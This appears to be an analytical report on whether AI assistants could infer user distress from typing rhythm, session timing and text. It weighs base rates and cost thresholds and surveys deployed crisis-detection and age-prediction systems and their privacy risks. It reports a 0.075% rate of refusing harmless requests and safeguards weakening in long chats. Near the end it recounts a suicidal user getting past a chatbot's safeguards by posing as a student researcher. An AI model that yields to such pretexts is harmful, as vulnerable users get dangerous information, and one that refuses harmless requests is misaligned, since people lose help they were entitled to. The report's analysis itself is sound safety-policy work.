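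*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) calculates how accurate a model would have to be to justify its cost in American primary care. It counts a programme as worthwhile if it costs no more than $150,000 per year of healthy life gained.

| Response to a flag | Yearly healthcare cost per person | Reduction in suicide attempts | PPV needed for suicide attempts |
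|---|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and follow-up calls | $96 | 17% | 0.8% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 1.7% |

These values are low because a suicide attempt is so harmful. Doctors accept similar odds in other decisions, such as offering blood thinners to people with an irregular heartbeat and a yearly stroke risk of 0.6% to 2%. An assistant might also reach people whom health services miss. Only 50.3% of adults with serious thoughts of suicide had received treatment in the past year, according to SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026).

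The imaginary test's PPV of 1.2% is above 0.8%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the 0.8% refers to people who would go on to attempt suicide, while OpenAI's 0.15% refers to people whose conversations already indicate planning or intent. Ross and colleagues took the benefits of treatment mostly from studies of people who had sought emergency help, often after an attempt, and had no primary care data on harms such as stigma. A message from an assistant may also help less than a phone call from a trained person.

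Spittal and colleagues object that such calculations can favour tests that miss most of the people who need help. Follow-up calls could be cost-effective even if the test had a sensitivity of just 17%, and so missed five in six of these people. The objection is strong for a hospital that could offer care to every patient who has harmed themselves, but weaker for a provider that can't phone hundreds of millions of users.

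### Choosing a cut-off by its costs

The costs of the two kinds of error determine how sure a provider should be before it responds. Let p be the probability that a user is in distress, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. The provider should therefore respond when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 1% chance of distress. If it is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10%, and if the two are equally harmful, it is 50%. The threshold for showing a helpline number could therefore be far lower than the threshold for calling the police. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* similarly rules out relying on such models for coercive measures such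 as involuntary psychiatric holds, but says they may be useful for guiding low-risk help.

However, M includes only the harm that a response would have prevented. Showing a helpline number that most people ignore has a low F but also a low M, so a mild response doesn't automatically justify a low threshold.

The threshold also applies to each user's own probability. Flagged users may average 1.2% even if many of them are below 1%, so a PPV above the threshold doesn't justify every flag. The provider needs scores that match real probabilities. A score of 90% may be accurate in a study where half the participants are distressed, but the same evidence about a user from a population with a base rate of 0.15% would give a probability of only 1.3%. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that the developers of 41 suicide models had rebalanced their data in ways that exaggerate the base rate, and only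 one of those models had been corrected afterwards.

At a base rate of 0.15%, the test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is useful only if a miss is between about 83 and 3,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. The test makes 83 false alarms for each correct flag, so acting on its flags does more harm than good if a miss is less than 83 times as harmful. Among the users it leaves unflagged, about one in 3,000 has the condition. If a miss were more than about 3,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, it would be better to respond to everyone, for example by showing all users a helpline number, and the provider would have no reason to analyse anyone's typing.

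## What is known about typing to AI assistants

No published study appears to have tested typing rhythm against a measure of distress in people using a chat assistant. The few studies of typing to assistants have measured mental effort, expertise or the topics people write about. Studies of chat between people are a little more relevant, but most measure the emotion in a message rather than the writer's state. Both kinds of study are still useful because they show what else affects typing in a chat window and how much information timing adds to the words.

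### Hard tasks and halting typing

*Typing Behavior in Human-LLM Interaction* (Schütz, Cherif and colleagues, 2026) compared easy tasks with hard ones, and desktop with mobile devices, in 36 people working with a language model. The researchers recorded keystrokes and asked participants to fill in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire whose scales include mental demand, effort and frustration. On hard tasks, people pressed significantly more keys, typed more slowly, paused more and reported a heavier workload. The device mattered less, though people on mobile devices wrote slightly less and typed slightly more slowly.

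Depression researchers have also looked for slow typing and long pauses, and some of the phone studies found them. A provider that detected them in a chat window could not tell whether the user was depressed or stuck on a spreadsheet formula. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) treats a writing interface as a sensor of mental load, and cites a review of 76 studies that supports keystroke timing as a real-time alternative to asking people how hard they are working.

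An invented example shows how much task difficulty could matter. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 chat sessions involve a distressed user, and that typing is slow and halting in half of those sessions, whether the task is easy or hard. Suppose also that 30% of the other 9,800 sessions involve hard tasks, and that typing is halting in half of the hard sessions and a tenth of the easy ones. An alarm for halting typing would then flag 100 sessions with a distressed user and 2,156 without, and 1,470 of those false alarms would come from hard tasks. Halting typing would be five times as common with distress as without it on easy tasks, but equally common on hard tasks, where the alarm would give no information about distress.

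A provider could try to adjust for difficulty, as it could for the device. It usually knows which device someone is using, but difficulty depends on both the user and the question. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 students worked on chemistry, computer science and business tasks with a chatbot that recorded their keystrokes. They rated their own expertise for each of 1,270 queries. Those who rated themselves more expert left shorter and less variable intervals between keys when typing technical terms. Irregular typing was the best-supported sign of mood disorder in the phone studies, but here it was associated with writing about an unfamiliar subject.

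Hard questions and distress also tend to occur together. Someone asking how to contest an eviction or what a biopsy result means has a hard task and a good reason to be upset. A model that discounted slow typing on hard questions would therefore discount it for many of the distressed people it was meant to identify.

Schütz and colleagues did not measure distress, which may affect typing more than a hard task does, or differently. They also found that keystrokes did not predict how useful people considered the model's output. This is at most weak evidence that typing reflects effort better than opinions or feelings, because people type a prompt before they see the answer.

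The missing study would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask for a rating of distress with every query, as Park and colleagues did for expertise. If each participant did easy and hard tasks on both good and bad days, the researchers could separate the effects of distress and task difficulty on typing.

### How much typing a chat contains

Even if distress had its own effect on typing, a provider would need enough typing to measure that effect. The best evidence on how much young people write comes from *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), a study of what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. The data came from an optional keyboard in Aura, a monitoring app that parents install on their children's devices.

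Maheux and colleagues analysed the text that young people typed, not their typing rhythm, although they call it keystroke data. A language model sorted each user's text from one app on one day into themes such as using AI as a tool, role-play and emotional support, and the researchers checked its accuracy against human coders. They had no measure of wellbeing, so the study can't show which of the young people were in distress.

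On a typical day with one app, a user sent six messages (the median), and a typical message had about seven words. That is about 40 words a day, or roughly 200 key presses at five per word. On at least a quarter of the days, the user sent only two messages.

The table shows estimates of how much two timing features would vary by chance in samples of different sizes. The estimates assume that backspaces make up 15% of key presses, that the intervals, excluding long pauses, have a standard deviation of 150 ms, and that key presses are independent. The standard error is the typical size of this variation.

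| | One message | One day with an app | One week with a research keyboard (Zulueta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses | 34 | 200 | 9,791 |
| Standard error of the backspace rate | 6.1 points | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Standard error of the average interval | 26 ms | 11 ms | 1.5 ms |

In Liu and colleagues' study, the backspace rates of patients with mood disorders and healthy people differed by 2 percentage points. In Vesel and colleagues' data, severe depression changed the typical interval between key presses by about 7 ms. Both differences are smaller than the chance error in a day's messages. The real errors would be larger, because people delete several characters in a row, so key presses aren't independent.

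A provider could pool messages over a longer period, but it would need about 49 typical days of use to collect as much typing as the research keyboard collected in a week. Half of the young people used AI apps on four days or fewer in nine months, and three-quarters on 11 or fewer, so most would never supply enough typing for a personal baseline.

Users of one app sent a median of six messages a day, but a few wrote far more, which raised the average to 45. The maximum was 2,865. On the busiest quarter of days, users sent at least 27 messages, or about 900 key presses. Timing features would therefore work best for heavy users and worst for someone who opened an account to ask one question while distressed.

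Heavy users' messages are also hard to interpret. The days with the most words involved violence, followed by sexual role-play, romantic role-play and emotional support. A teenager writing a fight scene is expressing a character's anger and may be enjoying it. But Maheux and colleagues suggest that some young people may cope with distress through role-play instead of asking for help. If so, the words could mislead a content-based system, and the way they type might in principle reveal distress that isn't apparent from the story, but nobody has tested this.

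These figures cover only people under 18 using mobile apps. Adults working at a computer may write longer prompts, though they can also paste in much of the text.

### Whether timing adds anything to the words

Providers already have the text that users type, so keystroke timing is worth collecting only if it improves on what the text alone can show. Text analysis could flag someone who has never mentioned their mood. *Development and Evaluation of a Chatbot-Based System for Early Detection of Depression* (2026) describes a chatbot that avoids medical checklists and looks in ordinary conversation for three features associated with depression: frequent first-person pronouns, pessimistic expressions and an obsessive-compulsive style of writing.

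The clearest gain from adding timing comes from Park and colleagues, although they predicted expertise rather than distress. A language model estimated each student's self-rated expertise on a five-point scale. Its average error was 0.488 points using the words alone and 0.398 using words and typing, 18% lower. When one computer science expert asked the chatbot to explain everything it knew about two scheduling methods, the model mistook the expert for a novice from the words alone. It corrected the mistake when it also had data showing that the expert typed fluently.

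Typing alone was much less informative, with an average error of 0.790. About half of the queries were rated "novice", so guessing "novice" every time would have given an error of about 0.95. The model was also given ten earlier queries from the same student, with the student's ratings, and could have learned the student's usual level from them. It did worse when the examples came from other people. Park and colleagues warn that fatigue, an unfamiliar keyboard or a different device could also change the typing features.

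Three studies have compared words with typing as signals of emotion or mood. For *Towards Understanding Emotions for Engaged Mental Health Conversations*, Sim, Fortuno and Choo (2024) built a chat program like those that mental health helplines use. They showed short emotive videos to 31 people, who each then discussed their reactions in the chat with a member of the research team. Two annotators labelled the emotion in each message. The researchers compared models that used GPT-4's analysis of the conversation with models that also used typing features.

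Adding typing data improved the models' F1 scores for happiness, surprise, fear, anger and how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was, but by an average of only 0.007. (F1 combines positive predictive value and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect.) The models did better without typing data for sadness, disgust and neutral messages.

This comparison favours the words, because the annotators read them to decide the correct answer. If someone wrote "I'm fine" while feeling awful, the annotators would probably have labelled the message neutral, and a typing model that detected the distress would have been scored as wrong. Sim and colleagues also excluded people with diagnoses such as anxiety, to avoid upsetting them, so their results are weak evidence about people who are already unwell.

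In *Predicting Social Dynamics in Interactions Using Keystroke Patterns*, Goodkind (2023) tested whether how people typed helped to predict the sentiment of their messages. He recruited 196 people for 16-minute chats in which they recommended films and television programmes to each other, and human annotators rated the sentiment of the messages from 1 to 5. His text model was VADER, which scores sentiment with a word list and some rules about emphasis.

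*Learning Language and Multimodal Privacy-Preserving Markers of Mood from Mobile Data* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used a better reference measure for this purpose. Its data came from 17 adolescents in a study of young people at high risk of suicide. Each morning, participants rated from 0 to 100 how they had felt over the last day. The researchers sorted 1,641 of these ratings into negative, neutral and positive, and tried to predict the category from what the participants had typed in all their phone apps.

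| Prediction | Measure | Words alone | Words and typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative message (Goodkind) | Variation explained | 21.6% | 33.0% |
| Exact sentiment from 1 to 5 (Goodkind) | Variation explained | 26.9% | 27.0% |
| Daily mood, best text model (Liang and colleagues) | F1 score | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Daily mood, weakest text model (Liang and colleagues) | F1 score | 0.526 | 0.587 |

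In these emotion and mood studies, timing mostly helped when the text model was weak. It improved some of Goodkind's word-list results and the weakest model of Liang and colleagues, but it added almost nothing to the best model of Liang and colleagues or to GPT-4. In Park and colleagues' study of expertise, however, timing helped a capable language model. Typing may show expertise more clearly than mood, or their text model may have had more room to improve.

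Goodkind's gain for positive and negative messages is also uncertain, because he measured how well the models fitted the messages, and a more flexible model nearly always fits better. Adding typing to the positive-or-negative model changed its AIC, a score that penalises extra flexibility, by only 1.8. The evidence was stronger for telling very positive or very negative messages from neutral ones, where typing raised the variation explained from 34.4% to 46.5% and improved the AIC by 6.7.

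*Keystroke Dynamics*, a 2023 survey, describes an earlier study in which analysing typing and text together identified emotions more accurately than analysing either alone. But according to the survey, the combined result counted as right only when both methods gave the same answer. If the researchers left out the cases where the methods disagreed, they probably left out many of the difficult ones, which an assistant would also have to judge.

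Typing alone predicted mood in Liang and colleagues' study. The best model had an F1 score of 0.577, compared with 0.191 for always guessing the most common mood. Some of this performance may have come from recognising the participants. When the researchers altered a neural network to conceal who was typing, its score from keystrokes alone fell from 0.514 to 0.347, while its score from words alone fell only from 0.563 to 0.526. The alteration may also have removed some information about mood. These results are hard to reconcile, because the altered network is also the weak text model that improved most when typing data was added.

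Words were also far from perfect for predicting mood. The best text model classified 65.8% of days correctly, compared with 40.2% for always guessing the most common mood. Liang and colleagues also tried BERT, an early language model, and it did worse than counting words. They suggest that informal messages full of typos and emojis differ too much from BERT's training text. Current language models handle such messages, and long conversations, far better, so these results probably understate what a provider could now infer from words. Improving on current models' predictions with timing would also be harder.

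None of these comparisons tests the most important case, a user whose words show no sign of distress. Typing patterns could have an advantage there even if they add little on average. Showing this would require a measure of distress that doesn't come from the messages, and enough people who feel bad while writing about something else.

### Late nights and long sessions

The hour of use and the length of a session are separate signals from typing rhythm, and each needs its own evidence.

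Much of the evidence on chatbots concerns how often or how much people use them. Perlis and colleagues found a link between frequent AI use and depressive symptoms. That link is not evidence about time of day or session length, and it is only a weak reason to suspect that a particular frequent user is depressed.

The phone studies found no clear link between mood and either night-time use or unusual daily patterns, so they give little reason to treat late-night use as a warning sign. Chatbot use could be different, since someone awake at four in the morning may have nobody else to talk to. But others who write at that hour are working nights, feeding a baby or finishing an essay.

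Longer sessions could even indicate less distress. Vesel and colleagues found that people who were more depressed had shorter typing sessions. This finding may not carry over to assistants, because the study measured sessions on a phone keyboard, whereas a visit to an assistant can include long stretches of reading. A provider would need evidence from its own users before deciding whether to treat long or short visits as a sign of distress.

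Maheux and colleagues used word count as a proxy for engagement, and emotional support was among the themes with the highest counts. But a provider that looked for distress on the days with the highest word counts would mostly find something else. Users sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness on 3% of the days they used an app, while violent themes and sexual role-play each appeared on 15%. The researchers argue that what young people do with a chatbot will probably affect their wellbeing more than how much they use it.

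Lonely people may have long sessions because they turn to a chatbot for company, but long sessions may also cause loneliness. Maheux and colleagues warn that simulated relationships may take up time that young people would have spent with friends. Illness or insomnia could also increase both loneliness and use. Dependence is distinct from loneliness and distress. A programmer may rely on an assistant all day and feel well, and someone attached to a companion chatbot may feel distressed only when it is unavailable.

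A change in use is also hard to interpret from one company's records. Maheux and colleagues could not tell days without AI from days when a user had turned the Aura keyboard off. An assistant's provider has a similar problem when someone switches to a rival service or stops signing in, because a user who seems to have withdrawn may be using another chatbot heavily.

Combining these signals would help less than combining independent ones, because one harmless cause can produce all of them. A student with an essay due in the morning may write late at night, stay for hours and type slowly with many deletions. Suppose 2% of users are distressed, and a late hour, a long session and halting typing are each three times as common in distressed users as in others. If the signals were independent, all three together would multiply the odds of distress by 27, raising the chance of distress to about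 36%. If the three always appeared together, whether from a deadline or from distress, they would count as only one signal, and the chance would be about 6%.

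## How deployed assistants detect vulnerable users and what they do next

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all look for distress in what people write to their assistants, and none mentions typing rhythm when describing its methods. OpenAI does rely on hours of use and account history to pick out one vulnerable group of ChatGPT users, those under 18, regardless of their state of mind.

### Detecting distress from words

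OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains how the company trained ChatGPT to notice danger that becomes clear only across several messages. A request that looks ordinary on its own may be a sign of danger if the user wrote an hour earlier that everyone would be better off without them. OpenAI limited this work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it doesn't cover milder distress.

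When the earlier cue is in a different conversation, a model trained for safety reasoning records it in a short factual note, which OpenAI calls a safety summary. ChatGPT uses the note only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, which it doesn't specify, and separately from the general memory that personalises replies. A safety summary can partly substitute for a personal baseline, and it takes only one revealing conversation to produce.

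OpenAI published these results when it announced the summaries in May 2026:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Long single conversations, suicide and self-harm | Safe responses improved by 50% |
| Long single conversations, harm to others | Safe responses improved by 16% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | Safe responses improved by 39% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | Safe responses improved by 52% |
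| Relevance of the summaries to safety | 4.93 out of 5 |
| Factual accuracy of the summaries | 4.34 out of 5 |

The first four results show how much more often the model gave the intended reply in conversations written to imitate high-risk situations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. If the model gave the intended reply in 40% of the test conversations before the update, a 50% improvement could raise that to 60% if relative, or 90% if in percentage points. The results also don't include the sensitivity or specificity of detection among real users.

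The accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary can carry over into a user's later conversations. OpenAI checked for side effects in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests the summaries don't make ordinary replies worse, but it doesn't show how often the system writes one about someone who was never at risk.

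Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has a separate detector, which Anthropic described in December 2025. It is a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations and triggers a banner with links to helplines. According to Anthropic's protocol on suicidal ideation, the system also looks for people asking how to help someone else, and for fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm. A flag in Claude therefore doesn't mean that the system has classified the user as distressed. The banner should also appear for a worried friend or a novelist writing about suicide, and those flags wouldn't count as errors.

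Anthropic's published figures measure Claude's replies, not the classifier. On single test messages with a clear risk, the latest models at the time replied appropriately about 99% of the time. In longer conversations, the rate was 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models refused 0.075% of harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. This is the closest figure to a false-alarm rate. Common Sense Media (2026), which rates technology for families, found in its own tests that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and persisted when they changed the subject.

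Google's assistant, Gemini, also uses the conversation to detect when a user may need help. According to Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, it shows a "Help is available" panel when a user may need information about mental health, and a one-touch link to a crisis line when the conversation suggests suicide or self-harm. They give no accuracy figures.

Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a dedicated system built to find conversations in which a teenager refers, even subtly, to hurting themselves. Among companion apps, whose chatbots play characters, Character.AI links to a suicide helpline when a chat touches on self-harm, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services* describes a system that scans every message and refuses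 or replaces the chatbot's reply if it finds self-harm content.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

Age prediction is the closest deployed equivalent to detecting distress from patterns of use. It estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists account age, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age as signals. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. The system therefore combines usage data with conversation content, but OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributes.

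When the system predicts that a user is under 18, or is unsure, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or violent role-play, depictions of self-harm and some other material. An adult whose account is restricted gets an email and can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age.

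OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once another company, Persona, has verified it from the user's face or ID. Users can also object by email, but verification is the standard way to stop OpenAI from analysing their habits to estimate their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had put some adults in the teen version, and that they worried about losing privacy by verifying their age to leave it.

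OpenAI's two pages on the feature give no error rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults, which is a sensitivity of 88% for detecting minors. The Decoder also reports about 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, the system would miss about 12 million of them.

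The share of adults whom the system mistakes for minors is unpublished. If 100 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are under 18, each percentage point of error among adults puts 8 million adults in the teen version. With an assumed specificity of 95%, the system would correctly flag 88 million minors and wrongly flag 40 million adults, so 69% of the users it flagged would be minors (its positive predictive value). That is far higher than the value for the hypothetical test of suicidal planning, mainly because minors are a much larger share of users than people planning suicide are.

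Other companies also estimate age from behaviour. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 and introduced its own age checks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). According to Futurism, its in-house tool analyses chats and connected accounts. PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025) reports that the company also uses login information and activity on the platform, and that it, too, uses Persona for verification. Anthropic, which requires users to be at least 18, flags people who say in a conversation that they are younger. In December 2025 it was developing a classifier to detect subtler signs of age in what people write.

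KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment from Georgetown University, concludes that no single age signal is sufficient. Distress would be harder to infer than age for at least two reasons. School timetables give teenagers and adults a reason to use an assistant at different hours, whereas phone studies have found no clear link between mood and night-time use. Mistakes about distress would also be harder to correct, because an adult can prove their age with a passport but has no document that shows how they felt.

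### DeepSeek's keystroke clause

DeepSeek's January 2025 privacy policy is the clearest case of an AI assistant's provider disclosing that it collected typing rhythm. According to Mashable, the policies of Google, Meta and OpenAI did not mention collecting keystrokes at the time. Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them* noted that typing rhythm appeared in a list of technical information, between the operating system and the IP address. A company might collect typing rhythm with such data to recognise devices or block bots. The clause is not evidence that DeepSeek tried to infer anyone's emotions.

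South Korean authorities looked into DeepSeek, but it is unclear from public accounts whether the company ever recorded typing. Kim (2025) reports in *South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks* that the National Intelligence Service said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was collecting keystrokes. DeepSeek removed the keystroke clause from its policy five days later. The agency may have relied only on the policy's wording, but DeepSeek's later denial is its own statement, not an independent finding.

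The main findings of the country's data protection commission were about other data. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the commission found DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and had transferred data abroad without properly informing users or getting their consent. The commission asked DeepSeek to delete the transferred prompts.

DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (February 2026) groups the data the company collects under headings such as "Device and Network Personal Data" and "Log Personal Data". The company uses both to run, secure and improve the service, including by "monitoring interactions and usage across your devices". These headings are so broad that they may or may not cover typing rhythm. The policy also says the service isn't designed to process sensitive data, including health and biometric data. Using typing to detect distress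 would be hard to reconcile with that statement.

### What happens after a flag

A flag can lead to anything from a gentler reply to a visit from the police:

| Response | Example | Who else learns of the flag |
|---|---|---|
| A changed reply | ChatGPT withholds dangerous details and tries to calm the situation | Nobody |
| Another model | OpenAI's plan to send acute distress to a reasoning model | Nobody |
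| Crisis resources | Claude's banner and Gemini's one-touch link | Nobody |
| Human review | OpenAI and Meta, before they alert anyone | Company reviewers |
| A message to someone close | Parents at OpenAI and Meta, or an adult's Trusted Contact at OpenAI | The parent or contact |
| Emergency services | Meta, for posts on Facebook and Instagram | Emergency responders |

In September 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to transfer some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that reasons for longer before answering, whichever model the user had chosen (*OpenAI to route sensitive conversations to GPT-5, introduce parental controls*). The company said this model applied its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

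Parental alerts followed the same month. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a system in which parents and teenagers link their accounts, and software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. A small team reviews what the software finds. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parents have opted out. Human reviewers also check Meta's alerts, which launched in July 2026 and reach only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools.

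Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, extends the idea to adults. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains the steps:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Software looks for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern.
3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and only then can the conversation go to human reviewers.
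4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and suggesting that they check in. The message contains nothing from the chat itself.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), reviewers see every notification before it goes out and aim to finish within an hour.

Human review can remove many false alarms, but it is expensive. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates from OpenAI's estimates that more than 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. If reviewers spent five minutes on each person, OpenAI would need about 2,800 full-time staff. Limiting these alerts to teenagers with linked accounts and adults who have chosen a contact makes the workload manageable, but leaves most users out.

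Reviewers would also have little evidence to check if the flag came from how someone typed. When software flags a conversation about suicide, they can read it and judge whether the software misunderstood a joke or a short story. If a typing model flagged someone who was asking about a spreadsheet, they could not tell from the conversation whether the flag was a false alarm or a sign of hidden distress. They would either dismiss nearly every flag or approve them on trust.

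Companies have been most cautious about contacting emergency services. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, though it might refer cases involving threats to others (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025). A month later, it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager whose parents it couldn't reach. Saltz and Leibowicz compared six AI companies' policies as of February 2026 and knew of none that referred users at risk of suicide or self-harm to the police or connected them directly to a person (*AI and Suicide Prevention*, 2026).

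Meta is now building that step for its assistant, for adults as well as teenagers, modelled on its social media programme. Facebook has used software to look for posts that suggest a risk of suicide since 2017. When Meta learns of a post that suggests a credible risk, it alerts emergency services, which can visit the person. It made more than 19,000 such referrals across Facebook and Instagram in 2025, about 52 a day.

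Facebook's programme shows that a company can run such a system at scale, but not that the system works. Meta doesn't report how many of those people were in danger when help arrived or how many people in danger it missed, so nobody outside the company can calculate the system's positive predictive value or sensitivity. Users may also react differently if the police arrive because of a chat with an assistant, since a chat feels private and people usually write posts for others to see.

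### Whether the responses help

There is better evidence about how assistants reply than about how those replies affect users. OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations show improvements in their models' replies, but neither company's evaluation followed users to see whether they felt better, sought help or harmed themselves.

Assistants most often respond by offering crisis resources, but clinicians have doubts about offering only a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which "warm handoffs", where a provider connects the patient directly to the next source of care, worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. They also point out that an assistant that ends the conversation and displays a helpline number may abandon someone in a crisis. Gemini's one-touch link makes calling easier, but the user still has to press it.

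Claude's banner can also lead to a safety plan, a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says users can write one in about five minutes with a free tool from Koko, a mental health nonprofit. The cost calculation for American primary care assessed safety planning combined with follow-up calls, so a plan that someone writes alone may help less.

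Trusted Contact is too new for there to be evidence on outcomes, and it can help only people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that OpenAI spoke of "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The NPR reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a prompt to set it up, and a colleague who opened a new account didn't see one either. When the colleague asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, it first suggested she was thinking of another app.

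The clinicians NPR interviewed saw some promise in letting users nominate a contact. People who had struggled with suicidal thoughts told psychologist Ursula Whiteside's focus groups that they wanted a way to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, warned that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to nominate a contact. These people would also benefit most from a system that could detect distress they hadn't disclosed.

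Delays may also make alerts less useful. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported in 2025 that parents could expect an alert hours after a conversation was flagged. OpenAI's later target of one hour is much better, but Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation.

### Harm from false alarms and from misses

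An unneeded banner irritates a user only briefly, and Anthropic says it would rather show one than miss someone it could help. After a user sees the banner, it stays hidden for about two hours, which limits the annoyance.

Alerts to parents carry more risk, and Meta's position on them differs slightly between products. PBS's *Instagram says it will notify parents* reported that Meta, when announcing alerts about teenagers' Instagram searches, warned that sending too many could make them less useful. For conversations with its assistant, Meta alerts parents even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some parents will worry for no reason. OpenAI makes the same choice for its parental alerts. Neither company has published the share of alerts that were mistaken.

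The most serious false alarms would involve the police. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency intervention can go badly, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some avoid helplines because they fear being held involuntarily in a psychiatric hospital. This fear can also lead to missed cases, because people who expect such a response stop disclosing their distress. An assistant that called the police on a weak signal could therefore lose the disclosures that content-based detection depends on.

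In August 2025, OpenAI said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken over a long exchange. It also gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not have recognised the danger because the user sounded happy. Several families have sued AI companies over suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had combined a number of the mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

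But better detection would not have been enough in every case. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. According to NPR, she had hidden the depth of her distress from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. She told ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT suggested the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she called. Typing data could have added little to what she had already told it, and she needed to be connected with someone who could help.

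The writer Django Ellenhorn's experience comes closer to supporting the case for looking beyond what users disclose. Saltz and Leibowicz describe his account of getting past a chatbot's safeguards while he was suicidal, by telling it that he wasn't and that he was a student doing research. His typing might conceivably have differed from a real student's. But he asked about poisoning, so a content-based system could have offered him help without deciding whether to believe him.

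## What else typing data reveal and how the exposure can be limited

A provider trying to spot people like Ellenhorn, who deny that they are in danger, would have to record everyone's typing. It could use the same record to recognise people across accounts, since typing identifies people much more reliably than it reveals distress. It could also estimate their age, look for signs of illness and infer some of what they typed.

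### Recognising the typist

Companies sell typing recognition as a security check that the person using an account is its owner. The program compares new typing with stored samples and accepts it if the two are similar enough. Requiring a closer match keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine users rejected equals the share of impostors accepted. It is 50% for random guessing and 0% for a perfect system.

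Early tests of recognising people by their typing were small. *TypeNet* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2021) lists nine earlier studies, none with more than 315 people. The studies' equal error rates range from 0.05% with 50 people to 10.4% with 103. Acien and colleagues then trained a neural network on typing data from 68,000 people and tested it on others. *Type2Branch* (González, Stragapede and colleagues, 2024) reduced the error further.

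| | People tested | Typing | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acien and colleagues | 1,000 | Set sentences, computer | 2.2% |
| Acien and colleagues | 1,000 | Set sentences, phone | 9.2% |
| Acien and colleagues | 91 | Everyday typing, computer | 26.8% |
| González and colleagues | 15,000 | Set sentences, computer | 0.77% |
| González and colleagues | 5,000 | Set sentences, phone | 1.03% |
| González and colleagues | 10 | Everyday typing, computer | 9.1% |

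For most of these results, the system had only five samples of about 50 key presses for each person. When Acien and colleagues raised the number of people from 100 to 100,000, the error rate changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. González and colleagues got their lowest error rates by setting a separate threshold for each person. With one threshold for everyone, their error rates were about 3.3% on computers and 3.6% on phones.

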